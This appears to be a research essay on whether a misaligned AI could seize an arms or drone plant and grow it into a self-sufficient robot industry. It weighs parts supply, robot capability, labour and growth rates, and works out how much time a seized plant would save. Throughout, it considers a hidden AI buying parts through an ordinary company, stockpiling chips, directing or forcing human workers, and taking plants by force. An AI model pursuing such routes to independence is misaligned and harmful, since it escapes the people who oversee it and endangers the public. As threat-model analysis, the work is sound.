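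A robot would not need some of the imported parts that a drone needs. *Building the Arsenal* describes a chip called the AT7456E, which displays speed, height and battery level over the pilot's video. Only Chinese companies make it, and the alternatives are more expensive and harder to fit. A robot controlled by an AI could do without this chip because it would not need to display text on a screen. Other chips are harder to avoid. Even a simple power transistor has to be made in a semiconductor factory, which Ukraine does not have.

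Kullab (2026), in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*, reported in October that a dozen Ukrainian manufacturers still got most of their magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells from China. Ukrainian firms design thermal cameras but import the heat sensors and lenses. "Without this 5 percent, there is no camera," an executive at one of these firms, Odd Systems, told Kullab. He said Europe makes about 600,000 heat sensors a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million.

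### What export controls did, and did not do

China has tightened its export controls in stages. *Building the Arsenal* reports that China banned exports of long-range drones to Russia and Ukraine in June 2023, and began requiring licences for some engines, infrared imagers and radio equipment that September. According to CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power*, China restricted exports of flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras to both countries in September 2024. The British defence think tank RUSI (2025) reported that China was limiting or closely checking Ukraine's access to permanent magnets and had restricted exports of germanium, which is used in thermal cameras.

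The controls delayed parts and raised their prices but did not stop the trade. The Snake Island Institute and a Ukrainian industry group questioned 30 manufacturers for *Building the Arsenal*. All but one still imported parts from China, and 40% reported delays. By early 2024, flight controllers had become very hard to get and some components had tripled in price. Companies then bought through intermediaries in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. The head of Vyrii, the company with the nine-person assembly line, said using intermediaries added only 1 or 2% to the price and that the delays were a bigger problem.

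Ukrainian firms also replaced many Chinese parts with Ukrainian ones. Three years ago, Vyrii depended on China for nearly 90% of its components, and its founder told Kullab that 70 to 80% now come from Ukraine. F-Drones changed faster, according to DroneXL (2026). It started in 2023 with only Chinese parts, moved to Ukrainian frames and antennas within a year, and by 2025 was making its own flight controllers, speed controllers and radios. But RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's arms makers reveal the defense sector's most critical shortage* (2026) reported in June that China still supplied up to 40% of components at some companies, and that getting a steady supply of parts was harder than finding them.

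Customs figures show China's direct share of Ukraine's imported drone parts falling from nearly 90% at the start of 2024 to about 38% in the first half of 2025 and 28% in the first eight months of 2026. But Kullab warns that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. The figures also don't count Chinese magnets inside motors imported from other countries.

Defence24 reports that several Ukrainian companies make drones without any Chinese parts, and that two of these companies were chosen for an American programme to buy thousands of cheap attack drones. Doing this across the whole industry would be much harder. An executive at TAF Industries, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, told Kullab that using only Western parts might raise the price of drones by up to 60% and cut output by about as much. This is one company's estimate, but it suggests that losing Chinese parts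 would shrink the industry without ending it.

American progress is harder to measure. CSIS reports that the Pentagon often cannot tell who supplies its suppliers, so a drone with an American label may have Chinese magnets in its motors. An AI that captured an American drone plant could depend most on a supplier that neither it nor the plant's former managers had heard of. DJI, a Chinese company, holds about 90% of the American commercial drone market. In October 2024, China barred its manufacturers from selling to Skydio, an American drone maker, and the Kyiv Independent reported that Skydio developed backlogs.

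Ukraine has taken about three years to get this far, with hundreds of companies, foreign support and access to most of the world's markets. An AI known to be hostile would face a much tighter embargo, but one that bought parts through an ordinary company might have an easier time than Ukraine, because no government would have a reason to stop the sale. These export controls are therefore better evidence that a hidden AI could keep buying parts than that an openly hostile one could.

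A rich buyer can also take over the supplier. According to *Building the Arsenal*, TAF's founder was negotiating for the whole output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month when Russians bought the factory. In another case, Russians bought a Chinese firm's motor production lines, moved some of the equipment to Russia, and then stopped ordering from China. An AI with enough money could try the same with a reducer maker. If that worked, the AI would no longer have to buy reducers from outside, but the factory would still need steel, bearings and cutting tools.

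### Closure on the Moon

In 1980, a NASA summer study examined whether a 100-ton factory on the Moon could copy itself from lunar soil. Its engineers also had to work out which parts would come from outside, and all of those would have to arrive by rocket.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the study's published report, warned that it is easy to make a machine look self-copying by giving it very complicated parts. A robot that only had to insert a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot would, in a sense, have reproduced. The mathematician John von Neumann's early design for a self-copying machine had a milder form of this problem, because the machine picked the parts it needed from a "sea" of spares and joined them together. A drone plant that assembled robots from kits would also depend on ready-made parts, which other companies would have to keep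 supplying.

Freitas and Zachary ask whether the system can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. After weeks of trial and error, a shell factory might be able to make a robot's gears, but only a few good ones a day, which would be too few and too slow.

They also calculated how much lunar soil the factory would have to process. For each chemical element n, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of product are

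Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

where Oₙ is the element's share of the product, Iₙ is its share of the soil and Eₙ is the fraction the factory manages to extract. If a machine is 1% copper, the soil is 0.01% copper and the factory extracts 93% of it, each kilogram of machine takes about 108 kilograms of soil. The element with the highest R sets the total, since the same soil can supply the others.

A factory designed around 18 elements could get everything it needed from 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product, while one that used the 84 elements in American industry would need nearly 3,000. Either could reach more than 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less. Because most of the effort went into the last few percent, Freitas and Zachary suggested that importing 5 to 10% from Earth might be cheaper. Earlier studies had also found that 90 to 96% closure was possible for space factories that were not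 meant to copy themselves. Nobody knew how small a fully self-sufficient machine economy could be.

Metzger and colleagues planned to start with less and close the gap gradually. Their first set of equipment weighs about 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, 3D printers and three humanoid robots. Electronics make up only about 390 kilograms, or 5%, but they are the last thing the lunar industry would be able to make for itself.

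At first, complete machines come from Earth, followed by finished boxes of electronics. The third generation of equipment makes circuit boards and simple components but still needs imported chips. It also builds the structural parts of new robots, but their cameras, computers, motors and sensors still come from Earth. The fourth generation builds chipmaking machines, the fifth makes chips, and the sixth makes everything. The chips are cruder than Earth's, but good enough for machines designed to use them.

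In the slower version of the plan, Earth sends a total of 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the industry ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots. In a faster version, Earth sends 41 tonnes, and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes of equipment and 100,000 robots. Metzger and colleagues call their model very rough, and it assumes technology that did not yet exist, including better 3D printers. But the order in which things become possible is probably more reliable than the dates. The industry can make frames early but motors, sensors and chips only late, which has also been the pattern in Ukraine.

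### What is different on Earth

Metzger and colleagues assumed that launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit would cost about $10,000, and that delivering a kilogram to the Moon would require launching four into orbit. At $40,000 per kilogram delivered, a planner would care a great deal about weight. Weight hardly matters on Earth, where an AI could truck in a 20-ton milling machine for a small fraction of the machine's price. But it might be unable to get even a gram of chips if nobody would sell them.

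A robot factory that made everything except electronics might therefore have 95% closure by weight and still stop when its chips ran out. A more useful measure would list each outside part, the number of independent companies that make it, and how long the plant's stock would last. Few independent companies make chips, but the plant could store enough to last a long time because chips are small. A 100-ton industry that was 5% electronics would need about 155 tons of electronics to double five times, or eight truckloads. An AI could collect that in advance if it knew which chips its future designs would use.

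Earth also has rich ores and plenty of air, water and carbon, but its resources are scattered across many countries, whereas the lunar factory mines what it needs nearby. A shell factory in Pennsylvania has no rare-earth mine or lithium refinery, and capturing a drone plant as well would not provide either. The AI could reduce the problem by using fewer kinds of materials, as the 18-element factory does. Some electric motors work without permanent magnets, and a robot that stays in one building can run on a cable instead of a battery. Such robots would be heavier or less capable, but an AI might accept that to gain independence.

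The AI could also salvage parts, as in Byrnes's scenario. Ordinary motors and wire would be easy to find, but precision reducers would be much harder to find.

The lunar industry's suppliers want it to succeed and send labour as well as parts, help that an AI at war with people would lack. In the early generations, people on Earth steer the robots by remote control. Metzger and colleagues expect this workforce to keep growing, at considerable expense, until the robots can work on their own.

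## Could robots, or people taking orders, do the work?

Even a plant with the right machines and a full warehouse needs someone to load the lathes, connect the wires and clear the jams. A misaligned AI would need robots that could do this work, or people willing to follow its instructions.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated in 2026 how soon AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that it would keep multiplying even if everyone died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

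Lee has watched a much simpler robot spread slowly. Six years earlier, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but that still hasn't happened. Lee suspects that the robots needed a lot of engineering and human maintenance, and that profits were too small to pay for fast growth. He doubts that the company was waiting for a breakthrough. Even after someone builds a humanoid with all of a person's physical abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

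Cotra replies that companies already make humanoids in the thousands or tens of thousands. These robots are not very useful yet, but she suspects the main problem is their software. If she is right, one big improvement in AI could make all of them useful at once. Lee would not be surprised if AI were clever enough within ten years, so he and Cotra disagree mostly about the robots' bodies.

### Hands and repairs

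Dancing is easier for robots than picking up something fragile, Lee argues, because a fragile object needs exactly the right amount of force. Human hands have many touch sensors and move very precisely. The interviewer, Clara Collier, added the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack sensors that could record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. She also gave a common reply, that a robot hand might combine pressure sensors with infrared, much as self-driving cars make up for the limits of cameras with radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light).

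Cotra is unsure whether today's robot hands are good enough. She would like to know whether a company could build a great hand for $100 million, which would mean the obstacle is cost. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs, though people might have to give machines bigger knobs. This supports the idea that an AI could use a captured factory, because it could rebuild the plant's benches, fixtures and switches to suit its robots.

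Lee also worries that robots wear out quickly. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a person can work for decades. Cotra asked whether he would extrapolate the trend, as people do with solar panels, if production of good robots were doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but thinks reliability is much harder to forecast. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% turned out to be very hard.

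Wear would matter less to an AI with only a few robots. Lee says that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could keep repairing or replacing robots that broke down every week. If each repair took another robot eight hours, robots working around the clock would spend about 5% of their time on repairs, a small loss for an AI that paid no wages. Spare parts would be a bigger problem. If each breakdown ruined a reducer, a thousand robots would use up a stock of 100,000 reducers in less than two years.

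### The last 1% of the work

Cotra suggested that millions of robots might one day sustain a population of AIs with the help of only thousands of people, who would do the odd jobs left over in almost fully automated factories. Lee disagrees. He expects companies to keep using specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job, with a person to bring the parts or fix the machine when it stops. Such jobs exist all over the world, and include climbing telephone poles, crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables, and being on site at a mine in Chile. Lee doesn't know whether this work takes millions or hundreds of millions of people, but he is confident that thousands would not be enough.

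His argument applies more to an arms plant's suppliers than to the plant itself. A few people or robots could walk from machine to machine inside one factory and do whatever the automation could not, but they could not also do this at the plant's suppliers, such as the mine in Chile.

Cotra mentions another route, in which a superintelligent AI directs people and robots in biology laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AIs would probably find a way to build them, but thinks it might take decades. An AI that took this route would have little use for an arms plant.

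### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. This is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to write down.

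Cotra has two replies. Companies may train AI on these tasks, because automating them would be profitable, and the AI would then already have the knowledge. Or AI may become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee was not sure how profitable it would be to automate chip plants further. Machines presumably do most of the routine work there already, and the remaining workers are there partly to fix the machines, which takes the kind of knowledge that is hardest to pass on. Cotra answered that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips, so companies will be under pressure to automate whatever slows its expansion. Lee agreed that more chip plants would be profitable, but he still doubted that automating physical tasks would speed up their construction much.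 Collier asked about the many suppliers further up the chain, where automation would be less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work, much as a single kind of AI model learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

Her first reply is weaker for an arms plant than for a chip plant, because few companies would profit from training an AI on the quirks of one old forging press. Her second reply is stronger, because a mistake on a lathe usually wastes only a piece of steel and a few minutes. An AI could make many such mistakes, though it could not experiment so freely with explosives. But trial and error can go on for a long time without success. The automated shell factory at Mesquite never produced a usable shell, even with people there to fix it.

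### What robots do in factories at the end of 2026

Most factory robots are still mechanical arms fixed in one place. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* puts the number of industrial robots in 2024 at about 4.7 million, or 177 for every 10,000 manufacturing workers. In the 1980s, General Motors tried to run a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, without people, but the robots could not tell car models apart or paint properly, and the company eventually closed the factory.

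Modern robot arms are much more flexible. Foxconn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, took robots that had fitted home buttons on iPhones and reprogrammed them to install microchips. An AI could probably reprogram any robot arms it found in a weapons factory for new tasks. It would still need people. Siemens's factory in Amberg, Germany, makes about 20 times as much as it did in 1989, but it still has about the same number of workers.

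Humanoids do some factory work too, mostly handling and sorting parts. In March 2026, a robot from the Chinese company Xiaomi fitted nuts in a car factory for three hours with a 90.2% success rate (Maxam, 2026, *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*). By July, the rate was 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers. The robots had also reached 90% on two newer tasks, sorting console covers and folding boxes (辛, 2026, *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*).

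In November, Xiaomi announced that its robots had sorted covers for a full eight-hour shift. The robots met the factory's production needs for the day and corrected their own errors, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026). But Maxam notes that the company did not say how many parts the robots sorted or how often they failed. The result covers one simple job on one shift, so it is better evidence of endurance than of reliability.

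Small differences in robots' reliability greatly change how many people a factory needs. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, reports that Xiaomi's robots keep to a 76-second cycle but still need human help. An eight-hour shift has about 380 such cycles, so a robot would fail seven or eight times at a 98% success rate and 38 times at 90%. If each failure took a person five minutes to deal with, one person could look after twelve robots at 98% but only two at 90%.

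Some robots are already faster than people at narrow tasks. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), PIABOT Robotics claims that its G2 robot can tap holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker took about 18. In another trial, at an electronics manufacturer, the company counted 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. If that shift was typical, the failure rate is probably below one in 760, but the company may have picked a good day. Aitu, which makes sewing robots, reports a 97% success rate at separating pieces of one type of fabric for one product. Its general manager says humanoids can do individual steps well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

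One of the longest deployments of a humanoid robot was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, which used a model called Figure 02 for 11 months. It worked ten-hour shifts placing sheet metal for welding, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Joins the Assembly Line in Europe*. Its successor sorts parts. A BMW vice president told reporters in June that "they're still slower than humans," according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026). In the same article, Ben Armstrong of MIT says there are often simpler and cheaper ways to automate sorting, which fits Lee's view that specialised machines will do most of the work.

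An arms plant being converted would be harder for robots than a settled car factory, because its layout and tasks would keep changing. The best available test of robots in unfamiliar places comes from homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots from the American company Figure finished 56% of their attempts at household tasks in 30 homes that were new to them. The same robots finished only 9% when Figure left its data on human behaviour out of their training. Better training alone made this large difference, which supports Cotra's view that software has been holding robots back. But a robot that fails almost half the time would need a person nearby.

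The number of robots in the world is also a poor guide to how much work they do. AGIBOT, a Chinese robot maker, has built 20,000, according to 温 (2026), in *机器人也有“考核标准”了 智元发布首个“工时KPI”Worken*. The company now proposes to measure

useful work = active robots × hours each works by itself × relative output

If relative output means speed compared with a person, 100 robots working 16 hours a day at half human speed would do as much as 100 people on eight-hour shifts. Most humanoids fall far short of that. Epoch AI wrote in April that most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and that most of the robots could not do much useful work. The Star reports that the United States banned imports of Chinese humanoids in July, so an American arms plant would also have fewer to choose from.

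### Staffing a robot factory

Until robots improve, people would have to build most of them. Epoch AI estimates that building enough factories to make ten million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 people, and running those factories would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

The estimate starts from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by the American robot maker Agility, which has a target of 10,000 humanoids a year. Epoch AI assumes that RoboFab will reach 60% of the target, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars in a car factory. At that rate, making ten million robots a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Each would take about 2,000 people to build. Battery factories need about as many people to run as to build, and car factories need two or three times as many, so running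 the 20 robot factories would take 40,000 to 120,000 people.

The true number of operators could be much higher. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and with the same number of workers per square foot, building ten million robots would take nearly 800,000 people. Epoch AI acknowledges that RoboFab's plans imply a figure above its range, but expects large factories to need fewer people per robot. Its estimate also leaves out the people who make the motors, reducers and chips.

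A single plant would need 40 to 120 people to make 10,000 humanoids a year at Epoch AI's ratio, or nearly 800 at RoboFab's. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and Epoch AI thinks people could train for them while the factory was being built. So a large arms plant could probably staff a robot assembly line from its own workforce if the parts kept arriving.

### People with phones and earpieces

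An AI might also get much more out of each worker. Forethought predicts in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI will direct human workers before robots replace them, because this only requires smarter AI. Workers could carry phones whose cameras and microphones let the AI monitor their work. The AI would advise each of them, coordinate large projects and use the recordings to improve the factory's methods.

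Forethought guesses that this could raise physical output across the economy about tenfold. It multiplies three factors (2 × 3 × 2 = 12) and rounds down.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | About 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average; American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour | Advice cannot replace strength or years of practice, and pay is a rough guide to output |
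| Better-run firms | About 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | Top firms may also have better machines and staff |
| More manual workers | About 2 | A guess about how many office workers would switch | New workers need machines and materials too |

Some of these gains probably overlap, since well-run firms may attract the best workers. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it is uncertain how large the gains would be. The idea that AI direction would help is much better supported than the figure of ten.

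The gain would be smaller for one captured plant, because the third factor depends on office workers across a whole economy changing jobs, and a single plant could not count on that. Without it, Forethought's figures allow at most a sixfold gain. There is some evidence for the second factor from Vyrii, the Ukrainian drone maker, which at least tripled each worker's output by dividing the assembly into small steps. But Vyrii did this without an AI in charge, and a plant that has already reorganised has less left to gain.

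Machines also limit what faster workers can achieve. Suppose a lathe takes ten minutes to cut a part and the worker takes five minutes to load and measure it. If the worker became twice as fast, the total would fall from 15 minutes to 12.5, so output would rise by only 20%. Where people assemble things by hand, output could double. An AI giving instructions would therefore help a drone plant more than a shell factory, as long as the drone plant could get enough parts.

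The AI could also use the cameras to learn tacit knowledge, by studying what experienced workers did when a machine malfunctioned. But the cameras would not record how tightly a worker gripped a part or how a tool felt as it began to wear. Workers would have to describe these things, and those who distrusted the AI might choose not to.

Lee thinks an AI could run a society of people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything people do. He doubts that people would put up with this, and thinks the AI would still need tens of millions of them. An AI that people trusted could hire workers, while an openly hostile one would need forced labour.

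### What the staff of an arms plant know

People would do almost all the work in a captured plant. Some plants have robot arms or driverless carts, but few are likely to have robots that could replace their workers. There seems to be no study of whether arms workers could build other kinds of machines, so the best clue is the work they do now.

Drone workers know how to assemble things, so someone who fits motors on Vyrii's line could quickly learn a similar step on a robot. Epoch AI says drone makers in Ukraine began in small artisan workshops, yet production rose to more than two million small attack drones a year. That suggests people can learn this kind of assembly fast. But workers can fit motors well without knowing how to make them, and they don't learn to build a lathe on the line. The engineers who design and test the drones would be more useful for building robots, though there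 are fewer of them.

Machinists and press operators at a shell works know how to shape metal. Their skills probably transfer well, since Kelley and Watkins found people who made a military part one hour and an industrial part the next. Building a machine tool takes other skills, such as aligning long slides and finding the cause of tiny errors. Fisher Body had learned such skills by making its own dies. An arms plant with a good toolroom, where staff make and repair dies and fixtures, might have a few people with them. A plant that bought its tooling from contractors might have hundreds of skilled operators but nobody who could build a machine tool.

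The AI would need the explosives line's workers while it was safely clearing the building, but most of their specialist knowledge would be of little use afterwards.

Most arms workers could assemble robots from parts, many at a shell factory could make some of those parts, and only a few could make the machines that make parts. The AI could replace an assembler with almost anyone, given an earpiece for instructions and a few days to practise. If the toolmakers and repair staff left, it might have to wait months or years for others to learn their work.

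## How fast would a seed grow, and how much time would a plant save?

Suppose an AI had solved the problems of machines, parts and labour. A captured plant would then be worth having if it let the AI build a full robot industry much sooner. The time saved depends on how fast the industry can grow and on what the AI would have without the plant.

### How fast could a whole economy of machines grow?

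The most detailed estimate is by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI can do all the work people do, including physical work through robots, but that technology otherwise stays the same.

He begins with input-output tables, in which the American government records what every industry buys from every other. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. Other tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

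Next, Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. Today there is little point in building far more factories, because there would not be enough people to staff them. An automated economy can manufacture the robots and chips that new factories need.

The last step uses a method of John von Neumann's to find the fastest possible growth. The economy consumes nothing and reinvests everything, and for each product

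output = materials that industries use up + replacements for worn-out equipment + g × equipment in use

where g is the growth rate. An invented economy with one industry shows how this works. It produces 100 units a year. It uses up 40 as materials and 10 to replace worn-out machines, which leaves 50 for expansion. If it has 72 units of equipment, g is 50/72, or 0.69 a year. At that rate the economy doubles in one year, because machines built in January help to build more machines in February. With 402 industries there are 402 of these balances, and von Neumann's method finds the mix of industries that satisfies all of them with the highest g.

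Binder finds that output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years counting construction time. Growth is much slower now because people consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces what has worn out.

The result holds under several changes to the assumptions. Robots and chips are a small share of output, so making them ten times as expensive would hardly change it. An economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months. One that instead replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would take closer to two years than one to double.

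It could also grow faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from Binder's longer series, estimates a doubling time of four to eight months if industries changed their methods to suit cheap robot labour. Some of the better methods are old. A steel mill in 1947 needed more workers than a modern mill but less machinery for each ton of steel, which is an advantage when robot labour is cheap. This slightly strengthens the case for an ageing shell works, but only for an AI that already has plenty of capable robots.

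A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that such growth is possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the calculation assumes full automation.

### One plant is not an economy

The more serious limitation for an AI with a single plant is that Binder's economy contains all 402 industries, in the proportions that make it grow fastest. An arms plant is a small part of one or two of them. It makes almost none of its inputs, so it has no growth rate of its own in von Neumann's sense.

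One comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* describes a smaller case that is closer to a shell works. An engineer had estimated that a machine shop staffed by people could copy itself in about a year, and that a shop with machines a fifth of the normal size, running day and night, might do it in about five weeks. The engineer called this analysis much cruder than Binder's. A machine shop presumably buys its steel, motors and electronics, so the estimates cover only how fast it could cut metal for another shop if the rest arrived on time. They still suggest that slow machining would not be what held an AI back.

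The economists Jones and Tonetti raise a more general worry about missing pieces. In their model of an economy with "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly hold back total output. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could do the last one. He expects that AI would probably have learned to do that task too by then.

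His reply works well for a country whose people are willing to change jobs, but it would work for a captured plant only if the workers stayed.

### Building time slows fast growth

A new factory produces nothing until somebody finishes it, and this costs a fast-growing industry more than a slow one. If r is the growth rate with no delay, and L is the average time in years between putting resources into new equipment and using it, the actual rate is

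g = r × e^(−gL)

An industry that would double in 12 months without delays takes about 16 months if the delay L is six months, 19 months if L is a year, and 24 months if L is two years. The delay also reduces the benefit of better machines. Doubling r would cut the doubling time from 12 months to 6 with no delay, but only from 24 months to about 16 with a two-year delay.

Epoch AI reports that Tesla's factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while similar projects in the West usually take two years or more. L is shorter than the full building time, since builders add materials gradually and the last machines arrive just before the factory opens. If L is about half the building time, an AI building at the usual Western speed would double its industry in roughly 19 months, and one building at Shanghai's speed would do so in about 15. A very capable AI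 might build faster than either, but it would still have to wait for concrete to harden.

### Two simpler estimates of about a year

Forethought reached a similar figure in two simpler ways. It assumed that physical technology stays at today's level and that AI can control robots as well as people control their own bodies.

One way to estimate growth speed is to compare the value of equipment with the value of what it produces each year. A $1 billion factory that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year can produce the equivalent of a second factory in that time. American manufacturing has about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year, so it would take about two years to produce its own value. Forethought thinks excellent AI management could make this two to four times faster, and estimates about a year or less.

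Forethought's page gives both dollar figures in billions, which is probably a misprint. The official table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) lists manufacturing's value added in 2022 as $2.6845 trillion. A capital stock of only $5.4 billion is also impossible, because companies spent $124 billion on manufacturing structures in that year alone, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Private fixed investment*. American businesses already had $127 billion of buildings and equipment in 1925, according to the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. Even construction firms, a much smaller industry than manufacturing, had $458 billion of capital in 2022, according to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*.

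The misprint does not affect the estimate, because both figures are wrong by the same factor and only their ratio matters. A table on the same page also inverts the formulas for both estimates. The doubling time should be capital divided by yearly output, as it is in the text.

The starting estimate of a two-year doubling time is too long because it ignores the output of the new equipment. If each new machine went to work at once, the same figures would imply doubling in about 17 months. But the estimate also counts the large amounts of food, medicine and clothing that American factories make, which can't be used to build more factories, and this error makes the estimate too short.

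Forethought's other method is to calculate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night might do three times as much, and directing it well might double that, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Binder assumes a $30,000 robot and a wage of $30 an hour, and gets six weeks.

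A robot's payback time is much shorter than the time an industry takes to double, because the industry also has to double its factories. A robot's price today includes only a small share of its factory's cost, which is spread over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, robot sales would have to cover that cost in one year instead of ten. Forethought raises its estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years for this reason, then lowers it to about a year or less because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

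All these estimates are close to the one-year doubling time that *AI 2027* assumes for an isolated robot economy. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Forethought thanks Binder for suggesting its first method, so the estimates are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Today's economy is the wrong shape

The one-year figure also applies to an economy that has already reorganised for growth. Binder modelled the change from today's economy separately, using a simpler set of 71 industries. In this model, electricity generation would take about four years to double, because it is already large and needs a lot of expensive equipment. It would double again in another two years. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

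Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive in the early years, as investors compete for machinery and construction workers. Machine tools would be in short supply. This is one of the better arguments for a shell works, because an AI that already had lathes would not have to wait behind other buyers. But a shell works would be most valuable during a boom that people were paying for, when a trusted AI could probably get many other factories too.

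### How much sooner would the AI get there?

Binder's simplest version of the transition is a single equation, which also makes it possible to estimate what one plant is worth:

K′ = gK + I

K is the value of the machines and buildings in the automated industry, and K′ is how fast that value grows, in dollars a year. The industry reinvests what it produces, which adds gK. People or companies outside it add I, in the form of money, machines or materials.

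Now suppose the AI gains a plant worth P. It skips the time it would have spent growing from K to K + P. To find that time, let X = K + I/g. Then X′ = gX, so X grows by a factor of e^(gt) in t years. It reaches X + P when e^(gt) = 1 + P/X, and therefore

time saved = ln(1 + P/(K + I/g)) / g

With a one-year doubling time, g is 0.69. The table shows how much time a $2 billion plant would save an AI that already had $2 billion of other machines. The last column assumes that 28% of the plant is usable. That is the fraction of replacement cost that aerospace equipment fetched in the sales Ramey and Shapiro studied.

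| Outside investment a year | K + I/g | Time saved, whole plant | Time saved, 28% usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2 billion | 12 months | 4 months |
| $1 billion | $3.4 billion | 8 months | 2.6 months |
| $68 billion | $100 billion | 10 days | 3 days |
| $219 billion | $319 billion | 3 days | 1 day |

The last row uses the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis figure for total American investment in manufacturing structures in 2025. The row above it uses less than a third of that amount. In *AI 2027*, investors put trillions of dollars into the special zones, so one more plant would add little for an AI in that position.

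A year's head start would be large for an AI with few machines and no allies. Its industry would be twice as big at every later date as it would have been without the plant. A ten-day head start would make it 2% bigger.

Retooling would reduce the time saved. If the plant took eight months to convert, the AI's other $2 billion of machines would have grown to about $3.2 billion by then, and the plant would save eight and a half months instead of twelve.

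A whole country's arms plants would save more time, but perhaps less than their military importance suggests. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. KTI industries, by value added and share of GDP* (2024) puts value added in American weapons and ammunition at $8.8 billion in 2022, about 0.3% of all manufacturing. If this industry has two dollars of equipment for each dollar of value added, as manufacturing does overall, its equipment is worth about $18 billion. Adding all of it when K + I/g is $100 billion would save about three months, or less than one month if 28% were usable. The category probably leaves out most drones and missiles, which statisticians often count with aircraft, so the true figure for arms plants could be much higher.

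Faster growth later would not change these answers much, because a plant acquired at the beginning saves time while growth is still slow. Forethought expects robots to become easier to make with experience, so that their growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings in their number. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with its researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, discusses a case for doubling every week. But if the growth rate depends only on the industry's size, an AI that starts ten days ahead will keep that ten-day lead as growth speeds up.

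### Seizing a plant could cost time

The same equation gives a simple test of whether taking a plant by force would be worthwhile. Suppose that doing so ended all outside investment. The AI would gain P but lose I/g, so in the long run it would come out ahead only if

P > I/g, which means I < gP

For a $2 billion plant and a one-year doubling time, gP is about $1.4 billion a year. An AI that gave up more outside investment than that would reach a large robot industry later than if it had left the plant alone. If only 28% of the plant were usable, the limit would be about $390 million a year. The size of the AI's other holdings does not affect this comparison.

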